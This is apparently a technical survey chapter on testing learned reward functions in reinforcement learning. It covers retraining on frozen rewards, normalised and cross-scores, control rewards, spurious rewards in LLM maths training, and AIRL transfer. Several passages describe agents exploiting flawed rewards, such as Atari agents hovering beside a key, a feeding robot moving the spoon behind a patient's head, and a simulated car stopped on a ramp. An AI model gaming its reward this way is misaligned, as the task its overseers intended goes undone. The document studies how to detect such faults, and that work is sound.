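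Researchers should log the learned return and the true return for the same episodes throughout training. If the learned return keeps rising while the true return falls, the agent is exploiting the learned reward. The true return alone isn't enough to detect this, because it also falls when training becomes unstable.

The scoring rule matters as much as the budget. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues averaged the success rate over the last 20% of training, measured on voyages by ships that were not in the training data. If they had reported the peak instead, the weighted-sum reward would have looked more than four times as good as a random policy, rather than twice as good. Experimenters should not use the true return to decide when to stop training or which agent to keep, since a user of the reward would not have it.

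### The Atari test of 2018

Ibarz and colleagues ran an early version of this test on nine Atari games: Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Pong, Private Eye, Q*bert and Seaquest. Their agent learned from human demonstrations and from a reward network trained on comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds. In most experiments a program made the comparisons, up to 6,800 per run, using the game's score as the true reward. The researchers blanked out the score on the screen so the network could not read it.

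They ran each experiment three times. For the retraining test, they took the reward from the best run in each game, froze it and trained an agent from scratch. They then compared its score after 50 million steps with that of the co-trained agents, which had trained for just as long.

The researchers expected a finished reward to make learning easier, since the new agent would not have to cope with the errors of the reward's early versions. But the frozen reward did not give significantly better results in any game than online training, in which the reward and the agent develop together. The results were much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the runs they plotted for these games, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the score collapsed.

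Private Eye is the most surprising of the three because the co-trained agents' scores would have led a reader to expect an excellent reward. With the full number of comparisons, plus extra ones generated from the demonstrations, those agents averaged about 52,000 points, while the same algorithm trained directly on the game's score averaged 42,500.

Ibarz and colleagues attribute the loopholes to the timing of the learned reward. The learned and true rewards mostly agreed well when summed over 1,000 steps of a successful agent's play, but less well over 25 steps. Suppose the network gives its reward just before the player picks up a key, instead of at the pickup. The total is still right for an agent that always goes on to take the key, but a new agent may learn to hover beside the key and collect the reward repeatedly.

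Poor exploration may also explain some of the shortfall if the retrained agents did not have the demonstrations, which the paper does not specify. The researchers picked these three games because they are hard to explore, and agents made no progress from comparisons alone in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. But poor exploration would not make the predicted reward rise sharply as the score fell, so the plotted runs are good evidence of faulty rewards. It is less clear how common such faults are, because the test used only one reward per game.

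### Can online feedback repair the loopholes?

Ibarz and colleagues reply that such loopholes can be fixed while the reward is still being trained. When the agent starts to exploit one, judges see it in the clips and mark it down, and the next update removes the incentive. They saw temporary drops in score during online training, especially when the judgements contained errors, but they saw persistent exploitation only with frozen rewards. They conclude that a human should keep giving feedback during training. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) makes a similar case for language models. Its method keeps refitting the discriminator to the model's recent responses, because a discriminator fitted only to the early responses may reward features that no longer distinguish the model's writing from human writing.

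This is a good answer for someone who wants a single agent and can keep paying for judgements. It doesn't help someone who wants to reuse the reward, because the judges' corrections cover only the exploits that one agent found. A new agent may find others, and the judges will no longer be there to correct them. To make the reward reusable, a team could train a new agent on the frozen reward, have judges compare clips of any exploits, refit the reward, and repeat the process with another new agent. The team would still need to test the final reward on agents that weren't used to repair it.

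Training new agents on a frozen reward sometimes works as well as online training, or better. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used simulated walking robots to test rewards that also encode how the environment responds to actions. New SAC agents trained on these frozen rewards closely matched or beat both the co-trained agents and agents trained on the true reward. With more than 200 pieces of feedback, they learned faster than agents trained on the true reward. When the rewards didn't encode this information, new agents did better or worse than the co-trained agents, depending on the amount of feedback. The Atari failures therefore may not carry over to other methods, and each new method needs its own test.

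### What a report of the test should state

- **Origin:** the data and algorithm behind the reward, and how many steps the co-trained agent trained for.
- **Selection:** the rule for choosing the run and checkpoint, when the researchers fixed it, and whether it used the true return.
- **Export:** the exact function, its inputs, and whether it includes a shaping term or the old policy's probabilities.
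- **Freezing:** how the researchers handled dropout, input noise and normalisation averages.
- **Scale:** the constants and the data they came from, or the settings of the running normaliser, and whether the mean was subtracted.
- **Episode ends:** whether the agent can end an episode, and what reward it gets for doing so.
- **Starting point:** anything the new agent received besides the reward, such as pretrained weights, stored experience or demonstrations.
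- **Algorithm:** the learning algorithm, network and settings, how they differ from the original ones, and which reward the researchers tuned them on.
- **Budget:** the number of training steps, also as a multiple of the co-trained agent's.
- **Curves:** the learned and true returns over the whole of training, for every run.
- **Score:** the measure of success, the part of training it covers, and the starting states or opponents.
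- **Sample:** how many separately learned rewards the researchers tested, and how many new agents they trained on each.

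## Which comparisons separate a bad reward from a failed training run

Suppose a new agent trains on a frozen learned reward and ends with a true return of 120. Researchers can conclude very little from this number alone. The task may be so hard that 120 is excellent, or so easy that random actions would earn 100. If 120 is poor, the reward may be wrong or the training may have gone badly. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to compare the agent with others, scoring them on both the learned reward and the true one.

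### The normalised score and its reference agents

The normalised score places the retrained agent on a scale between two other agents:

normalised score = (J_new − J_random) / (J_standard − J_random)

Each J is an average true return. J_random is for a policy that picks actions at random, and J_standard is for an agent trained on the standard reward, which in most test environments is also the true reward. If J_random is 20 and J_standard is 1,000, a retrained agent with a return of 120 scores (120 − 20)/(1,000 − 20), or about 0.10. The score falls below 0 if a misleading reward trains an agent that does worse than random, and rises above 1 if a well-shaped reward trains an agent that does better than the one trained on the standard reward.

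The agent at the top of the scale should use the same algorithm, network and number of training steps as the retrained agent. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) sets the top of its scale at the expert policy instead, which works well for measuring how close an imitator comes to its demonstrator. But if the expert trained for longer or with a better algorithm, an agent trained on the true reward might reach only 0.7, and a learned reward that also gave 0.7 would be no worse than the true one. Tuning the settings on the standard reward and then reusing them for the learned one also gives the standard reward an advantage.

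The scale becomes misleading when the agent trained on the standard reward barely learns, which often happens if that reward is a single point for finishing a long task. If that agent had earned 60 in the example above, the retrained agent would score 2.5, an impressive score that means almost nothing. Papers should therefore report the raw returns too.

A plain imitator is also worth including where there are demonstrations. Behavioural cloning uses the same data as the reward learner but does not learn a reward, so if cloning reaches 0.8 and an agent trained on the learned reward reaches 0.7, the reward has not yet proved useful in that environment. It may still prove useful in a changed environment, where cloned actions can stop working. The result depends heavily on how much data the imitator gets. Kostrikov and colleagues kept only every twentieth step of each expert trajectory, a common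 way to make imitation harder, and they note that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it gets full trajectories.

### Scoring both agents under both rewards

A low normalised score shows that something went wrong. To find out what, researchers can take the retrained agent and the agent trained on the true reward, and score each of them under both rewards. Here is an invented example:

| Agent | Learned return | True return |
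|---|---|---|
| Retrained on the learned reward | 900 | 120 |
| Trained on the true reward | 600 | 1,000 |

Training worked, because the retrained agent scores 900 on the learned reward, well above the 600 scored by an agent that is good at the task. The learned reward ranks the worse agent higher, so the fault is in the reward.

If the retrained agent had reached a learned return of only 400, training would have failed, because the other agent reached 600 and so a higher learned return was possible. The team could not yet judge the learned reward. It could train for longer, tune the settings or try another algorithm. It could also start a new agent from the policy trained on the true reward and continue training it on the learned reward. If the learned return then rose while the true return fell, the learned reward would be at fault.

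Both conclusions have limits. In the first case, the check proves that the reward ranks these two agents wrongly, but it leaves open what a perfect optimiser would do. A learned return of 900 may not be the highest possible, and a policy that scores 1,200 might be excellent at the task. In the other case, the training failure may itself be a weakness of the reward. A reward that is flat almost everywhere can rank every pair of agents correctly and still give an untrained agent nothing to learn from. "Unjudged" therefore applies only to how the reward ranks behaviour, because the reward has already done badly as a training signal for that particular algorithm.

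A high true return can also be misleading. If the retrained agent has a true return of 950 but a learned return of only 400, it has learned the task without optimising the learned reward very far. More training could lower its true return.

These comparisons work only if the agents' scores are comparable. Both agents should begin from the same states and play enough episodes to average out chance. Researchers should score them with the frozen reward network's raw output, since a running normaliser would put the two agents' scores on different scales. They should also apply the same discount factor as in training. An agent trained with a discount factor of 0.99 gives little weight to rewards hundreds of steps away, so it can look like a poor optimiser if its score counts those rewards in full.

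### High accuracy and a useless reward

Tien, He and colleagues applied this check to rewards learned from preferences in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). Their tasks include moving a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They trained an expert on the true reward, then recorded it while replacing between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. The 324 recordings give 52,326 pairs, and a program labelled each pair according to the true reward. They fitted a reward network to these labels and trained new agents on it for 1 million steps, with three random seeds. They also trained agents on the true reward for the same number of steps.

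The first number in each pair in the table is for the agent retrained on the learned reward, and the second is for the agent trained on the true reward. Tien and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Learned return | True return | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | Reward at fault |
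| Feeding | 97.6% | 277 / 124 | −27 / 129 | Reward at fault |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47 / 248 | Reward at fault |
| HalfCheetah, 780 pairs | 97.1% | 1,608 / 1,101 | 1,627 / 3,447 | Reward at fault |
| HalfCheetah, 7,140 pairs | 99.3% | 684 / 676 | 2,968 / 3,447 | Nearly a tie |
| HalfCheetah, 52,326 pairs | 99.7% | 191 / 816 | 1,237 / 3,447 | Training failed |

In the three main tasks, the learned rewards predicted preferences very well and the new agents optimised them successfully, but the agents performed the tasks very badly. The scratching robot trained on the learned reward succeeded in 1.3% of attempts, compared with 97% for the one trained on the true reward.

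The HalfCheetah rows show why the learned returns are needed. The reward learned from the largest dataset gives the good runner more than four times the return of the retrained agent, so it ranks the two correctly. A reader who saw only the true returns would conclude that this reward was the worst. Tien and colleagues blame the training run and expect that better tuning and more steps would produce a good policy from the same reward, which is easy to test.

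The faults in the other rewards came from coincidences in the data. Most recordings of the feeding robot show the spoon approaching from in front of the face. The network learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance. The two are equal while the spoon is in front, but the signed distance becomes negative behind the patient's head, and the reward scores that position even higher than feeding the patient. In Reacher, fast joint movement coincided with slightly higher reward in the recordings, so the new agent folded its arm and spun. The same network had correctly rated a recording of a folded arm below one of a successful reach, but its training data included few arms spinning at full speed.

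These held-out pairs came from the same kind of recordings as the training pairs, so they contained the same coincidences. Higher accuracy on them did not reliably lead to better agents. In experiments with label errors, some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse agents than rewards that were trained on fewer comparisons and reached 98.5%.

Another comparison by Tien and colleagues rules out the agent's limited view as the cause of failure. They hid all information about the food from both the reward network and the feeding agent. The agent retrained on the learned reward brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in 4% of attempts. An agent with the same restricted view, trained on the true reward, succeeded in 99%, so the view was sufficient for feeding the patient but not for learning the reward.

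When a team tests several learned rewards, it should apply the check to each one separately. Each reward has its own scale, so an average of learned returns across rewards has no clear meaning. An average of true returns can also hide a split between good and bad rewards. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid tasks with deliberate coincidences. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and calms when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success. On a version with lava, agents trained on rewards learned by the standard method had an average return of 8.7 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues found that the averages depended mainly on how many of the five rewards relied on the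 wrong feature. The typical reward in such a group is either good or bad, so the average does not describe a typical reward.

### The same reward with a different learner

Cross-scoring always uses a particular learning algorithm, and another algorithm may give a different result. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured the size of this difference for hand-written rewards in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. In their small grid world, an agent tries to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The team trained ten agents on each of 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed.

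They then changed one setting and ranked the functions again. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between those for two learning rates. The team also compared four learning algorithms on a smaller set of 107 functions written by experts, and tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 across the six pairs. So a reward function's rank with one algorithm was almost no help in predicting its rank with another.

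One of the expert-written rewards did well with DDQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, and badly with A2C, which adjusts a policy directly. Over 5,000 episodes, the DDQN agents spent 232,055 steps without hunger and the A2C agents spent 107. The researchers had picked this reward because the gap was so large. In 30 further runs the gap shrank but remained large, at roughly 139,000 steps against 15,000. The intended behaviour was the best policy under all 107 reward functions, at least when food and water were in neighbouring corners. The A2C agents were therefore probably poor optimisers of a reasonable reward, and cross-scoring would classify them as failed training runs.

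Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward and choose an algorithm. They report that 15 of the 22 people (68%) who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layouts overfitted their reward to their choice of algorithm or settings. For each of the 15, a reward they had tried and rejected did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. Some of them may have been unlucky, since an hour allows few training runs and every run is noisy. But a method that learns a reward alongside a single agent has much the same opportunity to overfit, and it may go through thousands of updates without anyone trying a second algorithm.

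A weak learner can also hide a fault in the reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards for four simulated environments and trained agents with networks of very different sizes. In one traffic simulation, the true reward is based on commuting time and the flawed one on average speed. Agents with small networks let their car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway didn't have to slow down, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

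The true return fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell sharply once the network passed a certain size, with little warning at smaller sizes. More training steps had a similar effect in the Atari game Riverraid, where the true return rose at first and then declined. None of this is inevitable. With another flawed reward for Riverraid, which penalised shooting, larger networks flew better and usually earned more true reward as well. (A few agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level.)

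In the traffic example, a team that tested only small networks would have approved the reward. Cross-scoring would not have revealed the problem, because the small agents' behaviour was fine. A team that tests larger networks also needs to train a new agent on the true reward at each size. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a larger network is exploiting the reward being tested or is just harder to train.

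### What an uninformative reward already achieves

A good normalised score can overstate the quality of a learned reward, because agents can partly solve some tasks without any information about the goal. The clearest examples are tasks in which the episode ends when the agent falls over. If every step gives a positive reward and the end of the episode gives nothing more, an agent earns more by staying upright, whatever behaviour the reward was meant to produce. Kostrikov and colleagues call this a survival bonus, and others call the resulting distortion survival bias.

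The usual reward in GAIL is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output. This reward is never negative, so an agent can collect more of it simply by making episodes last longer. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed an untrained discriminator's output at one half, so that every step was worth log 2, about 0.69. A robot that falls after 50 steps then collects 35 points, and one that stays up for 1,000 steps collects 693. They trained an agent on this constant reward in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Without using any demonstrations, the agent reached a true return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and beat behavioural cloning.

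An agent can earn about 1,000 in Hopper by balancing on the spot, because the true reward includes one point for every step the robot stays upright and episodes last at most 1,000 steps.

A positive reward does harm in tasks that the agent should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two places, A and B, and a goal. The expert goes from A to B and then to the goal. Another agent goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal. For these two routes, the ideal discriminator gives a reward of 0.69 for moving from A to B, about 0 for going back, and 1.10 for reaching the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route gets a total reward of 1.78 and the detour gets 2.44. In a simulation of a robot arm that had to reach or push blocks, an agent trained on this kind of reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

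The alternative reward log D is never positive, so it has the opposite fault of encouraging agents to end the episode early. This can look like skill if the task is to reach a goal quickly. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) traces both faults to an implicit reward of zero after the episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by also learning a reward for the state after the end. The 2020 paper points out that this can still hinder learning if an episode can end in several ways and only some of them count as success. Anyone who freezes a reward of this type has to export the reward for the state after the end along with the rest, or the bias will return when new agents train on it.

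A control reward is an uninformative reward that researchers use to train new agents exactly as they do with the learned one. It shows how well agents can score without useful guidance from the reward, so only the improvement over the control counts as evidence for the learned reward. Suppose that in Hopper, agents score 3,000 when trained on the true reward, 1,800 on the learned reward and 1,000 on a constant reward, while a random policy scores almost nothing. The learned reward's normalised score is about 0.6 when measured from the random policy, but only 0.4 when measured from the constant reward, because it adds 800 of the 2,000 points between the constant and the true reward.

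A random policy can't replace the control because it hasn't been trained. In Hopper, it falls over immediately and gets a return close to zero, while an agent can learn not to fall from almost any positive reward. Comparing the agent with a random policy therefore makes the learned reward look better than it is. Random opponents have a similar effect in games.

Which control to use depends on the task. Training on a constant reward equal to the learned reward's average shows what the agent gains from the reward's sign and the rules for ending an episode. If all episodes have the same length, as in HalfCheetah, a constant reward gives every policy the same return, so the agent has nothing to learn from. Researchers could instead use a frozen, randomly initialised network with the same architecture as the reward, or fit the reward to the same comparisons with shuffled labels. Shuffling is the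 stricter control because it keeps everything about the method except the information in the judgements, but it requires a second run of reward learning.

### Random rewards that raised maths scores

In one surprising case, a control reward improved a language model. Developers often train these models on maths problems by having a program give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for any other. Because the true reward is known, comparing it with a random reward shows how much of the improvement comes from training itself. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had specialised in maths. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 29.1 percentage points with correct rewards and by 21.4 points with random ones.

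By the rule above, rewarding correct answers accounts for 7.7 points, about a quarter of the apparent gain. The same random rewards often did not improve other models, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. A researcher who tested a new reward on Qwen alone, without a control, could have mistaken an uninformative reward for a good one.

The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. A constant reward is useless as a control because every answer's reward equals the average, so the model never changes. If a coin toss sets each reward, right and wrong answers are equally likely to be reinforced, so one would expect the model to drift without improving.

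Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which in GRPO limits how far an update can raise the probability of a token (a word or part of a word), typically to 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6, but for a token at 0.85 the limit would be 1.02, which is above any possible probability and so has no effect. Random updates could therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do. Qwen already tended to reason by writing code without running it, and the share of answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90%.

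Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. When they gave it the first 60% of each problem, it completed the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's rate was zero. They argue that random rewards helped the model retrieve answers it had memorised. They also found that part of the gain came from adapting to the chat format used in training, since the model's initial score was higher without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a related concern that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, may have reported starting scores that were too low, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

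To avoid memorised problems, Wu and colleagues generated long arithmetic expressions at random. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results, random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined its performance. This strongly supports their explanation, but the comparison is flawed because the correct and random rewards differed in more than whether they were informative. The correct reward gave partial credit for near misses, while the random one was still a coin toss.

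Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. When they repeated the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved when they switched it off. They also saw gains from random rewards in QwQ-32B and in a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, while a smaller Qwen maths model gained much less. They conclude that random rewards help strong models because most of the answers the rewards happen to reinforce are correct. But they acknowledge signs that MATH-500 had also leaked into the models used to make the Llama model, so its gains don't rule out memorisation. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm.

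Memorised test problems can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated problems. They used saved versions of OLMo 2 from different points in its original training. In one experiment, they trained two of these versions on identical recorded answers with identical random rewards, 16 times each. The earlier version came from the end of general training on web text, and the later one from just after the developers had started adding more task-focused data. When the recorded answers came from the later version, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since the answers and rewards were the same, the difference must come from the model being trained.

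*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes the cause as unsettled because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. It also concludes that benchmarks older than the model can make any reward look useful. For a retraining test, the cause matters less than the size of the effect, which researchers can measure for their own model by running the control.

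That control run could miss a rise in accuracy entirely if it used a different prompt or was done only once. Mao and colleagues trained a somewhat later version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on questions made of meaningless tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs. They also trained the later of their two versions on the earlier one's answers, and its accuracy rose by 4.5 points on average over 16 runs. One run went from 13.5% to 80%, so the other 15 gained less than half a point on average.

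## Testing whether the reward carries over to a changed environment or task

A learned reward can pass a retraining test in its original environment and still fail elsewhere. Suppose a hall has a left door to a goal room and a right door to an empty room. The only way out of either room is back into the hall. The true reward gives 1 for each step the agent begins in the goal room. In an episode of 100 steps that starts in the hall, the best policy visits the goal room 50 times and earns 50.

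Suppose a learned reward gives 1 for choosing the left door and 0 for everything else. Under both this reward and the true one, always going left earns 50 and always going right earns 0. A new agent learns to go left on either reward, so retraining in this building can't distinguish them. But if the two rooms swap places, an agent trained on the true reward learns to go right and earns 50 again. An agent trained on the learned reward still learns to go left, which earns 50 under the learned reward but 0 under the true one.

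This learned reward is the true reward plus shaping. The shaping potential is 1 in the goal room and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting, so the agent gains 1 for going left and loses 1 on leaving the goal room. That loss cancels the true reward for being there. After the swap, the shaping no longer cancels out because the bonus stays attached to the left door.

### When a reward is independent of the dynamics

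Fu and colleagues call a learned reward r′ disentangled, with respect to the true reward r and a set of dynamics, if both rewards have the same optimal policy under every dynamics T in the set:

π(a|s; r′, T) = π(a|s; r, T)

Whether a reward is disentangled depends on the set of environments. The reward for going left is disentangled with respect to any set of buildings in which the goal is always behind the left door. The definition is also all or nothing, and the paper leaves a graded version, which would allow for slightly worse policies, to future work. A transfer test gives a graded score for one change, so a good score is evidence that the reward is useful under that change, but not that it is disentangled.

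According to the paper's main theorem, a reward that depends only on the state is disentangled with respect to all dynamics if it produces the optimal policy in the training environment, the true reward also depends only on the state, and the training dynamics are decomposable. Dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to both in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

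The two-door building shows why this condition matters. The two rooms are linked because the hall leads to both, but the hall is linked to neither because no single state leads both to the hall and to a room. A state-only reward could give 1 for a step begun in the hall, 0 in the goal room and −1 in the empty room. A trip to the goal room would then earn 1 + 0 = 1 and a trip to the empty room 1 − 1 = 0, exactly as under the true reward, even if the rooms swapped places. But if a later version of the building let the agent wait in the hall, waiting would earn 1 per step, twice the rate of visiting the goal room, so a new agent would never leave the hall. If the original building had allowed waiting, it would have been decomposable, and this reward would already have trained the wrong behaviour there.

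The proof assumes that agents receive a bonus for acting randomly. The optimal policy then gives every action a probability that depends on how good it is, which reveals much more than the single best action. If r and r′ produce the same probabilities, some function φ of the state must satisfy

r′(s) = r(s) + γE[φ(s′)] − φ(s)

for every action. Neither reward depends on the action, so the expected value of φ(s′) has to be the same whichever action the agent takes. In a deterministic environment, all the states that can follow s must therefore share one value of φ. The links spread this value to every state, which makes φ constant, and r′ can differ from r only by a constant. (If the agent can end the episode, even a constant can change the best behaviour.)

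Fu and colleagues show that if the dynamics are deterministic and decomposable and AIRL's training reaches the ideal solution, the exported part of the learned reward, g, equals the true reward plus a constant, and the shaping part, h, equals the best return available from each state plus a constant.

They also state a converse, that a reward disentangled with respect to all dynamics must depend on the state alone. Their proof uses nearly the same two-door example, but the wrong room gives a reward of −1, so after the swap the agent receives −1 on every trip. The example shows that a reward that depends on the action can fail. But the converse is too strong as stated, because shaping computed from the actual next state leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics.

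### Does the condition hold in practice?

The main proof is less secure when chance affects where the agent goes. If an action can lead to several states, only their average value of φ has to match across actions. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states. One of them leads to all three with equal probability, and the agent can never leave the other two. All three are linked, yet they argue that AIRL can't extract a disentangled reward there. They propose a different condition:

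rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the optimal policy, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. The rank of P − I is its number of linearly independent rows, which must be less than |S| because every row sums to zero.

The transition matrix P is unknown in realistic tasks, so *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats it as random, with every way of dividing the probability among the next states equally likely. It then uses random matrix theory to study the singular values of P − I, because the number of nonzero singular values is the matrix's rank. As the number of states grows, exactly one singular value is zero and the rest lie close to 1 with high probability. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states show the same pattern. The result also holds if walls rule out a few transitions,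 although the singular values move away from 1 as the walls get wider. The paper concludes that the condition holds naturally, and that poor transfer comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL.

This conclusion doesn't follow, for two reasons. A random matrix of this kind lets the agent move from almost any state to almost any other in one step, whereas a robot or an agent in a maze can reach only nearby states. More seriously, the paper is wrong that the rank condition is sufficient. In a ring of rooms connected by one-way doors, the agent has no choices to make. The matrix satisfies the rank condition, but every reward produces the same behaviour, so demonstrations contain no information about the reward. The error in the derivation is averaging over the expert's actions, which discards the requirement that all actions agree. The older condition correctly excludes the ring,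 since no room leads to two others.

The theory explains why a state-only reward is a sensible choice, but it can't guarantee that a particular learned reward will carry over. Researchers still have to test that by changing the environment and training a new agent on the reward.

### The moved wall and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 for any action taken in one particular state. A version of AIRL whose learned reward depended only on the state recovered this reward. Under new transition probabilities, agents trained on the recovered reward behaved optimally, while agents trained on a learned reward that also depended on the action did only slightly better than a random policy.

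"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (AIRL) tests transfer in a maze where an agent must move a point to a goal. During training, the agent has to go around a wall on the left. In the test, the wall is moved so that the agent has to go around on the right. Only the AIRL reward that depended on state alone consistently led new agents to the goal. The action-dependent rewards encouraged the old route, which was now blocked.

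In the other test, the researchers learned a reward from a simulated four-legged ant that runs forwards. They then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The healthy ant runs sideways, but the disabled one has to turn to face its direction of travel and crawl with its hind legs. These are the mean returns over five runs:

| Agent in the disabled body | True return |
|---|---|
| New agent, true reward | 315.5 |
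| New agent, state-only AIRL reward | 130.3 |
| New agent, state-only GAN-GCL reward | −43.4 |
| New agent, state-action GAN-GCL reward | −44.8 |
| Old GAIL policy, without retraining | −58.8 |

The ant trained on the AIRL reward learned to crawl forwards, but its return was only about 41% of what training on the true reward achieved. None of the alternatives produced forward movement. The GAIL policy had been near-optimal in the healthy body, so its failure shows that the old way of running no longer works in the altered body.

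GAN-GCL's failure is weaker evidence, because the method had already done badly without any change of body. This earlier adversarial method, which judges whole trajectories instead of single steps, got a return of 460.6 on the healthy ant, where the expert got 1,537.9. In the maze, its two rewards scored −40.2 and −41.8, below the old GAIL policy's −29.9. These results can't show whether a well-learned reward of another kind would have transferred. AIRL's g was also a linear function, while GAN-GCL used a two-layer network. A linear function has far fewer ways to go wrong in unfamiliar states, so this restriction may explain part of AIRL's success.

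### Repeating the ant test

Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeated both tests with five runs of each method:

| Reward used to train the new agent | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −4.98 ± 0.29 | 432.66 ± 14.38 |
| AIRL, state only | −8.07 ± 0.50 | 175.51 ± 27.31 |
| AIRL, state and action | −19.28 ± 2.03 | 46.12 ± 14.37 |
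| EAIRL, state and action | −7.01 ± 0.61 | 348.43 ± 43.17 |

State-only AIRL again reached about 41% of the return from the true reward on the ant and clearly beat the version that also used actions. This replicates the original ranking well.

But the best learned reward in the table depends on actions. It comes from EAIRL, the researchers' own variant of AIRL. EAIRL replaces the freely learned shaping term with one based on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence where it ends up. It also uses empowerment to keep the policy from copying the demonstrations too closely.

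Qureshi and colleagues point out that the true reward in walking tasks usually includes a penalty for large actions, which a state-only reward can't express. Their ants trained on the state-only reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over. The theorem about state-only rewards doesn't apply to this task because the true reward also depends on actions. Restricting the reward to states can lower performance even when the environment and task stay the same. In the original AIRL experiments on HalfCheetah, the co-trained agent scored 891.9 with a state-only reward and 1,839.8 with one that included actions.

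*f-IRL* also learns a state-only reward, but it does so by matching how often the agent and the expert visit each state, so it doesn't need AIRL's separate shaping network. On the disabled ant, its reward led to a return of 141.1, compared with 145.5 for an older maximum-entropy method and 130.3 for AIRL. The AIRL figure is copied from the original AIRL paper because the *f-IRL* researchers couldn't match the published performance when they ran AIRL themselves.

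The lead of 141.1 over 130.3 therefore means little. The new agents learned with SAC in one study and with an older algorithm, TRPO, in the other, and the number of demonstrations in the original AIRL test is unknown. The paper also reports a return of 232.5 for its own method with up to 50 demonstrations, but this comes from the best random seed, while the AIRL figure is an average. (Its figure of −29.9 for the old GAIL policy is a slip. That is the maze score, and the ant score is −58.8.)

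### Which algorithm should learn the reward?

In its comparisons, *f-IRL* ran AIRL with SAC instead of TRPO, which may be why it couldn't reproduce the AIRL result. Zhang and colleagues found that rewards learned with SAC transferred badly, while rewards learned with PPO transferred well if SAC then trained the new agent.

Their experiments covered five changes. Three involved mazes:

- from an opening on the right to one on the left;
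- from an opening on the right to a more complicated maze;
- from a maze with two walls to the same complicated maze.

The other two changed the ant, one by disabling two legs and the other by doubling its leg length. The combination of PPO and SAC did well in all five. The two rewards carried to the complicated maze did about equally well there, although they came from different mazes.

The results also stayed good across all six checkpoints for each kind of task, so success didn't depend on choosing one particular checkpoint. The team took the maze checkpoints from between 4 and 5 million steps and the ant checkpoints from between 9 and 10 million, by which point it judged the reward to be fully learned. The test doesn't show how to recognise that point when the true reward is unknown.

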